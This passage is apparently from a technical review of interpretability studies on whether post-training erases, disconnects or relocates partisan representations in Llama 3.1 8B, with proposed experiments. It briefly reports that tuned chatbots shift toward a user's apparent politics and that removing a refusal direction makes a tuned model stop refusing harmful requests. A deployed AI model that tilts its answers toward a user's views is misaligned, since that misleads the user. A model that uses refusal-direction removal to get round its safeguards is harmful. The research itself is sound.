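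If each model writes its own answer in the activity test, the tuned model's activations may look less partisan only because its answer is more neutral. Giving both models the same text avoids this problem.

Decoding alone can't distinguish disconnection from relocation, because the information remains in the model in both cases. The effect test can tell them apart, but neither Kim and colleagues nor *The Amplifying Mirror* compared a tuned model with its base version.

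### Truthfulness and refusal after tuning

Outside politics, researchers have run several of these tests on base and tuned versions of the same model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. One separates true statements from false ones, and the other, which controls whether a tuned model refuses, separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

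The truthfulness direction carried over almost perfectly from the base model to the tuned model. Averaged over six collections of statements, a probe from the base model classified the tuned model's activations correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a probe from the tuned model itself. The base model's direction also flipped the tuned model's answers between "true" and "false" as well as the tuned model's own direction did.

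The refusal direction mostly didn't carry over to the tuned model. Du and colleagues tested this by removing the direction while the model processed harmful requests and adding it while it processed harmless ones.

| Direction applied to the tuned model | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From a version with supervised tuning only | 36% | 98% |
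| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The model with only supervised tuning was a separate Tülu 3 model, not an earlier stage of Meta's tuned model. The two developers' training apparently produced similar refusal directions from the same base model.

The Tülu version is an exception, and it shows why testing only one kind of intervention isn't enough. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction left its refusal rate on harmful ones at 99%. The direction could therefore trigger refusals in this model but wasn't necessary for them.

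Partisanship plausibly behaves like truthfulness, in that both are properties of text that a model can learn from pretraining, whereas developers mostly teach refusal later. A tuned model's neutral manner may be closer to refusal and depend on a mechanism that the base model lacks. In that case, the partisan direction could stay unchanged and pass the direction test even though the new mechanism overrides it.

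### Toxic language after DPO

Research on toxic language shows how training can change a model's output without removing the components that produced it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

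Lee and colleagues identified neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. DPO barely changed these vectors (cosine similarity above 0.99), but the neurons fired less because tiny changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

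So the toxic components survived but became less active, which explains only part of the improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each model before DPO, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. In Llama, this lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. Across the models, these neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts in very many neurons, some of which promoted the opposite of toxic language.

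The two results are compatible because amplifying a few components can bring a behavior back even if suppressing the same components does little to remove it. So finding a handful of partisan features inactive after tuning wouldn't explain the neutral output. Researchers would have to turn off the same features in the base model and measure how much less partisan its output became.

### A representation that tuning may have weakened

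*Aligned but Blind*, the study of racial associations, includes a case where tuning made a representation of race less active. The tuned Llama 3 8B represented an ambiguous "black" or "white" mainly as a color. To test this, Sun and colleagues copied the activations for these words into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. They scored how much more the copying raised the probability of "color" than that of "race", so a positive score means that color gained more.

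| Words in the original prompt | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", meaning unclear | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The names show that tuning hadn't erased the concept of race. The model still represented race strongly when the context made it clear, but no longer applied the concept to ambiguous words.

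The comparison with the base model is weaker than it looks, because the base model's scores barely differ between explicit colors and personal names, which any working measure should separate easily. The base model may represent both meanings of "black" equally, as Sun and colleagues conclude, or it may be bad at answering the question used to read its activations.

The researchers also trained the tuned model on 431 examples that used the ambiguous words to refer to race. Its rate of biased word associations fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, close to the unbiased 50%. But some of the training answers discussed workplace discrimination, so the model may have learned to avoid racial stereotypes as well as to recognize race.

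A political version of this experiment could use terms that are partisan in some contexts and ordinary in others, such as "choice" or "freedom". Researchers would first have to check that the readout distinguishes clear partisan uses from clear ordinary ones in the base model. Otherwise, a difference after tuning could come from the readout alone.

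## Llama 3.1 8B inside, before and after post-training

*The Amplifying Mirror* covered only the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam also looked inside the base model and concluded that post-training had left the model's partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output (the disconnection hypothesis). The hypothesis may be right, but we would expect to see much of Tam's evidence even if it weren't.

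### Scores along the partisan direction

Tam ran the 84 unfinished sentences through both models and took one activation per prompt at layer 18. Tam then scored each activation with the probe that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Higher scores are further toward the Republican side.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 1.753 | about 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

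Tam calls this compression, meaning that the partisan signal varies much less from prompt to prompt after post-training.

The range exaggerates the change because it depends only on the two most extreme prompts. The base model's range is 7.5 standard deviations wide, while 84 draws from a bell curve would typically span about 5, so a few unusual prompts probably account for the excess. The standard deviation, a safer measure, fell by a factor of 3.4.

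It's less clear what the narrower spread of scores after tuning reflects. Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model and acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore may not measure partisanship. Suppose the base model's own partisan direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the probe's direction, and the rest of the probe's direction picks up topic, which varies three times as much as partisanship. Topic would then account for about 90% of the variance in the base model's scores, and the narrowing could mostly reflect a smaller effect of topic.

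The prompt format could also explain the drop. Tam doesn't say whether the tuned model received the sentences as plain text or inside a chat template. As plain text, they end in different words, such as "would", "is" and "for". Inside a template, every prompt ends with the same marker, which opens the assistant's reply. An activation depends partly on the token at its own position, so identical endings would make the activations more alike, whatever post-training had done to partisanship. The variance of the scores was 91% lower in the tuned model. A template could produce that whole drop if the final words account for 91% of the base model's variance.

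The published outputs don't make clear which format Tam used. The tuned model's abortion answer reads like a chat reply, but several other outputs continue the sentence.

Template tokens matter a great deal in at least one other model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, which made its predictions diverge from normal. Restoring the chat model's own activations at the template tokens alone removed roughly half of that divergence in the first few words of the reply.

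Compression also isn't what post-training generally does to this base model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through the three stages of the open Tülu 3.1 recipe. They measured how many dimensions the last layer's activations effectively use:

effective dimensions = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

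Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th main axis. Two axes with half the variance each give 2 effective dimensions, while a 90-to-10 split gives about 1.4. The number of effective dimensions rose during supervised tuning and again during DPO. It fell only in the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

Meta also relied on supervised tuning and DPO, so its tuned model's activations may well have spread out too. Even then, partisan scores could still have narrowed. One check that needs little compute would be to measure the spread along a few hundred random directions at layer 18. If the spread fell by a similar factor along most of them, the narrowing would not be specific to politics.

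### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe reduces an activation to one number. To see what that number consists of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a short list of ingredients:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The vector b is a constant, roughly the average activation in the training data. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature fires on the given text. The network learns the directions through training to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible while keeping nearly all the z values at zero.

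Suppose each activation is two numbers, the constant b is (1, 1), and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, 5) is then the constant plus 3 times the first feature and 4 times the second, or the constant plus 5 times the third. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favor the description with fewer features, and researchers hope that features found this way match concepts people can recognize. They then name each feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

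Tam's first attempts at a sparse description used a standard penalty on the z values, but more than 27,000 of the 32,768 features still fired on an average activation. The final version keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. It loses some partisan information at layer 18, where a probe on the features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the full activations.

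### Five features that fell silent

Tam chose five recognizably political features and checked whether they fired on the 84 prompts. In the base model, they fired only occasionally. One that responds to anti-Biden rhetoric fired on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation. Another, which responds most strongly to tweets about social justice, fired on six prompts: those about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, but also those about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the tuned model, none of the five features fired on any prompt.

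The tuned model also used fewer different features overall. Across 84 prompts with 64 features each (5,376 slots in total), the base model used 706 different features and the tuned model used 244, so the average feature appeared on about 8 prompts before tuning and 22 after. On a typical prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 features.

Tam stresses that the policy features were at exactly zero in the tuned model, not just weaker. But this kind of autoencoder also sets a feature to exactly zero when it drops from 60th strongest to 70th, so a zero doesn't show whether the feature is absent or only weaker.

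Tam built the autoencoder from the tuned model's activations and found the five features through tweets that activated them there, so the tuned model still activates them when it reads a partisan tweet. They did not activate on 84 short, mostly neutral sentence openings.

It's also doubtful that these features did much to make the base model partisan. Neither of the two described above fired on "Medicare for All would", yet the base model still called the plan a disaster. They may have fired while the model was writing, but the counts cover only the prompts. Testing their effect would require switching them off while the base model writes and checking whether its text becomes less partisan.

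The drop from 706 features to 244 has the same weakness as the narrower scores. If all the tuned model's prompts ended in the same template marker, many of the same features would fire on every prompt. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features specific to the chat version of Gemma fired mainly on template tokens.

Their main result is that comparing two models through one dictionary of features can make shared features look unique to one model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, which gives each feature one direction per model. If a feature's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the feature looks unique to the chat model. With the standard training penalty, most of the 3,176 features that looked unique to the chat model weren't. Some were present in the base model, but so weakly that the penalty shrank their base directions to zero.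 Others carried information that the crosscoder had represented with different features in the base model. Keeping only the strongest features, as Tam's autoencoder does, largely solved this problem.

But Tam's autoencoder has a different problem, because it was trained only on the tuned model. If it fits the base model's activations poorly, it may represent them with many loosely related features, which would inflate the count of 706. Comparing how accurately it reconstructs the two models' activations would show whether this happened.

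### The offset and the formal register

The tuned model's scores averaged 0.169, slightly on the Republican side of zero. Since the autoencoder writes an activation as a sum, Tam could split the score in the same way:

h · w = b · w + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · w) + (reconstruction error) · w

| Part of the score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 | 8% |

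The constant is the same for every prompt and reflects where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale, so it doesn't measure how the tuned model responds to a particular question. Measured from that average tweet instead of from zero, the tuned model's offset is only about 0.055, less than one standard deviation of its own scores, and Tam reasonably doesn't treat it as a conservative lean.

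The features contribute little because they nearly cancel. On a typical prompt, about 34 of them push the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it back by 0.191. One feature, number 32143, provides about 14% of the total push towards the Republican side, which is equal to 79.4% of the difference between the two totals.

Feature 32143 is still informative, because it was the largest contributor on every prompt except the one about steak. The tweets that activate it most strongly cover subjects from the Afghanistan withdrawal to civil rights and fentanyl, but they share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, and the tone of a formal investigation. Republicans wrote 18 of the top 20. Tam concludes that the feature represents the formal, structured manner the model learns in post-training, and that it looks Republican only because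 Republicans used this format more often in the tweets.

This account is plausible and counts against relocation in this model. On this account, a formal manner replaced a partisan one, and it gets a slightly Republican score because of who wrote the tweets. Nothing in the decomposition suggests that the partisan content moved into the formal prose. Showing that would require evidence that the tuned model's overviews favor one side in their choice of arguments or words, which a score at the end of a prompt can't provide.

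The association between format and party may depend on when the tweets were written. Opposition parties tend to ask questions about events like the Afghanistan withdrawal, and Republicans were in opposition when it happened. In tweets from other years, the same format might be associated with Democrats. Either way, a register that looks Republican can't explain why tuned models move left on questionnaires.

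The figures for this feature don't quite match. Tam reports that its alignment with the partisan direction is 0.027, which at its average strength of 1.2 gives the reported contribution of about 0.03 per prompt. In the steering experiment, adding 3 units of the feature raised the score by 0.22, or 0.073 per unit, 2.7 times the 0.027 expected from the alignment. The mismatch may be harmless, because Tam rescaled each feature's direction to length 1 before steering. An original length of about 0.37 would explain it.

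### Steering both models

The features and scores are only correlated with what the model writes. To test for a causal link, Tam steered both models at layer 18 along six directions: two policy features, three register features and the full partisan direction. Tam ran 12 prompts at five strengths (−6, −3, 0, 3 and 6) for each direction, which produced 360 outputs per model. The 72 outputs at strength 0 are unsteered baselines.

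The table shows how far a push of strength 6 moved the partisan score.

| Direction | Type | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Full partisan direction | Control | +12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | Policy | +1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy | Policy | −1.28 |
| Energy, taxes and spending | Register | +1.29 |
| Institutional voice | Register | −1.16 |
| Formal discourse (32143) | Register | +0.44 |

These changes were identical in the base and tuned models. Tam takes this as a sign that the tuned model's representations still respond to steering even though its text doesn't. But the result is pure arithmetic. Adding α units of a direction d to an activation h changes the score by:

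(h + αd) · w − h · w = αd · w

The activation cancels out, so the change would be the same in any model with activations of this size, including one with random weights. The change therefore isn't evidence that the two models share a partisan structure.

The generated text is better evidence. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", and when pushed towards progressive advocacy, it called them a moral imperative and a strategic necessity. The tuned model described the programs neutrally both times. Since the features came from the tuned model, the base model's response suggests that the two versions share these directions. A random direction would be unlikely to produce political text that fit so well, although Tam didn't test any.

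Another of Tam's examples is weaker. When steered towards progressive advocacy, the base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but it had written the same words without steering. Only the details that followed changed, from a complaint about missing providers to a passage on the Hyde Amendment, which bans federal funding for most abortions.

Twelve prompts are also too few to show that steering has no effect on the tuned model. If none of 12 outputs turned partisan for a given direction and strength, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

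### Severed or weakened

Tam writes that post-training "severs" the pathway from partisan representations to text, but it can't have cut the pathway completely, because a strong enough push can still make the tuned model produce partisan text. In the steering experiment in *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the model along the full partisan direction made it call Medicare for All a nightmare for taxpayers. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam cites that experiment as proof that the partisan structure can be reactivated.

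Different push strengths could explain why the two studies' results differ. *The Amplifying Mirror* used pushes of 15% to 30% of the activation's length, while *The Neutral Mask* used fixed lengths of up to 6. A push of 6 would be stronger than the first study's range if the activations were shorter than 20 units, and weaker if they were longer than 40. A weaker push could explain why the tuned model's text stayed neutral.

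The effect of a push depends on its direction as well as its length. At the same setting, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only 12% as far as the full direction did. This figure may understate the feature's effect. A push of 6 along a direction of length 1 should raise the score by 6, not 12, so Tam must have either scored with a direction of length 2 or made the control push twice as long. If the control push was twice as long, the feature would be 24% as effective per unit of length. Either way, most of a push along a single feature is not along the partisan direction. Such a push may therefore leave the tuned model's output unchanged even if a similar push along the full direction would change it.

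On this reading, post-training raised the threshold, so a push that changed the base model's text left the tuned model's text neutral. Testing this would require results for the full direction, but Tam's examples show only the two policy features. Tam does write that the tuned model stayed balanced regardless of the perturbation. If that includes the full direction, the two studies conflict. The most obvious possible explanation is the prompt format, because *The Amplifying Mirror* seems to have given the model plain text. Post-training may block partisan content mainly when the model is acting as an assistant.

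One of Tam's examples suggests that some partisan content still reaches the tuned model's text. With the anti-Biden feature, the model described the diversity programs in terms of respecting "the differences of all employees". With the progressive feature, it described them as addressing "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalized groups. The model takes no position in either text, but in the second it explains the programs as their supporters would. Tam notes a subtle shift in framing but does not discuss it further.

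This may be the study's most interesting result on whether post-training suppresses political content or relocates it. Steering that changed the base model's stance changed only the tuned model's framing, which is what relocation would look like if the partisan direction also affected framing without steering. But this is a single pair of outputs, and ordinary variation between two samples could produce a difference of this size. Having raters score all 360 outputs for framing, without knowing which direction produced each one, would be a much better test than looking for examples.

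### What survives tuning in other domains

Studies outside party politics have made the comparisons that Tam's lacks. They don't all point the same way.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, moved activations between base and tuned models to see whether each could use the other's representations. They worked with small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and with pairs of sentences about gender, race and profession, one stereotyped and one not. They first measured how much more probable the model found the stereotyped sentence. Then they scrambled the word for the social group, which weakened the preference, and restored one activation at a time from the original run:

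recovery = (restored − scrambled) / (original − scrambled)

If the preference is 0.20 originally, 0.05 after scrambling and 0.17 after an activation is restored, that activation recovers 80% of what scrambling removed. The researchers then restored activations from the other version of the model. Base activations worked about as well in the tuned model as its own did, and tuned activations worked about as well in the base model. The preferences changed little. For profession, they grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

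So these stereotypes survived in both form and effect. But Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences, so the model could not add caveats or decline. A tuned model could show stereotypes on this test and still never write one in its own responses.

Du and colleagues copied activations between the base and tuned versions of a model as it judged factual statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." Base activations nearly always worked in the tuned model, but tuned activations often failed in the base model. The tuned model could still use the old representations, but it had also developed new ones that didn't work in the base model.

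Susceptibility to misleading cues seems to come mostly from tuning. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cues such as a casual hint at a wrong answer. These cues affected base models' answers much less than tuned models', and base models' activations carried a much weaker signal of the cue.

Tam warns that the model's neutrality is a mask, and that a user's apparent politics could upset the near-balance of partisan features and bring back the model's partisanship. Tests of deployed chatbots showed that tuned models do move towards a user's side. But if political cues behave like the ones Gupta and colleagues studied, tuning added at least part of that movement, and it need not be the base model's partisanship resurfacing.

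### The same information, read differently

The study closest to a proper test of disconnection is about social class. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether claims in social media posts were true. They kept the claim and the poster's profile the same except for the job, such as line cook or accountant, and compared how likely the model was to answer "false".

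The researchers examined OLMo 2 32B's activations at four stages: as a base model, after supervised tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. They gave all four versions the same plain-text prompt. At each layer, they averaged the difference between activations for lower-status and higher-status jobs to get a "status" direction. They then steered the model along this direction and along 40 random directions of the same length. After an exploratory round, they fixed their predictions and repeated the experiment on 400 new claims.

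Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage. The direction also stayed largely the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between the base and later models, but its effect changed. A push towards lower status made the base model slightly more likely to answer "true" and the final model slightly more likely to answer "false".

| Stage | Effect of a standard push towards lower status |
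|---|---|
| Base | −0.009 |
| After supervised tuning | +0.005 |
| After DPO | +0.009 |
| Final | +0.011 |

Positive numbers mean more doubt, and 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points for an undecided model. The model's answers reversed in the same way, by a total of 0.023, or less than 1 percentage point. The effect is tiny, but it appeared in new claims as predicted.

So information can survive post-training and keep its direction, yet affect the output differently. Tam's framework doesn't include this outcome. Once the structure is found to remain, the framework covers only whether the model still uses it, but the model may use it in a new way.

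The result also depended on the training recipe. Post-training produced the doubt about lower-status posters in the Tülu 3 model built on Llama 3.1 70B, but not in Meta's own tuned version of that base. A finding about Meta's Llama 3.1 8B may therefore not apply even to other tuned versions of the same base model.

AlDahoul and Zaki also tested party labels, using 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training made both 70B models doubt posters labelled "Proud Republican" more, relative to those labelled "Proud Democrat", by 0.021 with Meta's recipe and 0.064 with Tülu 3. In OLMo 2, this difference shifted by 0.024 in the opposite direction. In these results, the direction of the change depended on the base model, not the recipe. The researchers treat the results as secondary and didn't look for a partisan direction inside the models.

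Anyone planning a political version of their study can learn from the problems they ran into. Training changed a model's response to an emoji showing the poster's favorite color by up to 0.029, as much as the effect they were studying. Five of the 11 models they tried failed a basic check. Tülu 3 8B, a tuned version of the base model in Tam's study, distinguished true claims from false ones too poorly to be usable.

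### A decisive test

A political version could use Llama 3.1 8B. The Tülu 3 team released its model after supervised tuning, after DPO and in final form, so with the base model and Meta's own tuned version there would be five models to compare. Comparing the stages would show when a change happened, and comparing Meta's model with Tülu's would show whether the change depends on the post-training recipe.

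Researchers should find the partisan direction using pairs of short overviews instead of tweets, which mix party with format, topic and who holds power. Both overviews in a pair would present the same facts in the same format, but one would be framed from the left and the other from the right. The formal-register feature then couldn't be mistaken for partisanship. Researchers would train a probe on each model using half of the topics, then apply every probe to every model on the other half. This would show whether partisan information is present in each model and whether it lies in the same direction across models.

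All five models should receive identical plain text. Running the tuned models again with a chat template would show how much of their neutrality depends on the template.

The length of a steering push should be a multiple of the average difference between left-framed and right-framed texts in the model being steered, as in AlDahoul and Zaki's experiment. A fixed length such as 6 could be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another. Pushes of the same length in at least 40 random directions would show how much the text changes when a push has no political content. Ablation should set scores to the midpoint between the two sides rather than to zero.

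The outcome needs separate measures of stance and framing. One way to measure framing without waiting for the base model to write an overview is to give every model the same opening of one and compare the probabilities of two continuations, such as "death tax" and "inheritance tax":

slant = log P(right-coded wording) − log P(left-coded wording)

A similar comparison of "should" and "should not" would serve for stance. Raters from both parties could then check whether freely written answers show the same pattern. The hypotheses make different predictions for the tuned model:

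| Measurement in the tuned model | Erasure | Disconnection | Relocation | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe on held-out topics | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Effect of steering on stance | None | Much weaker than in the base model | Much weaker than in the base model | May reverse |
| Effect of steering on framing | None | Much weaker than in the base model | As strong as in the base model, or stronger | May reverse |
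| Effect of ablation on framing | None | Little or none | Slant shrinks | Slant changes |

Erasure is the strictest form of suppression. The two framing rows separate disconnection from relocation, and Tam's study lacks these measurements. The ablation row matters most because it tests what the model does without added steering.

If the tuned model turned out to be disconnected, researchers could locate the block by copying the base model's activations into the tuned model, one layer at a time, while both process the same partisan text. If the tuned model's output became partisan only when the copied activations came from a late layer, the block would probably lie in the layers before that one.

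None of this requires a large laboratory. AlDahoul and Zaki's whole project, which used models of up to 70 billion parameters, took about 30 hours of computing time on rented graphics processors.
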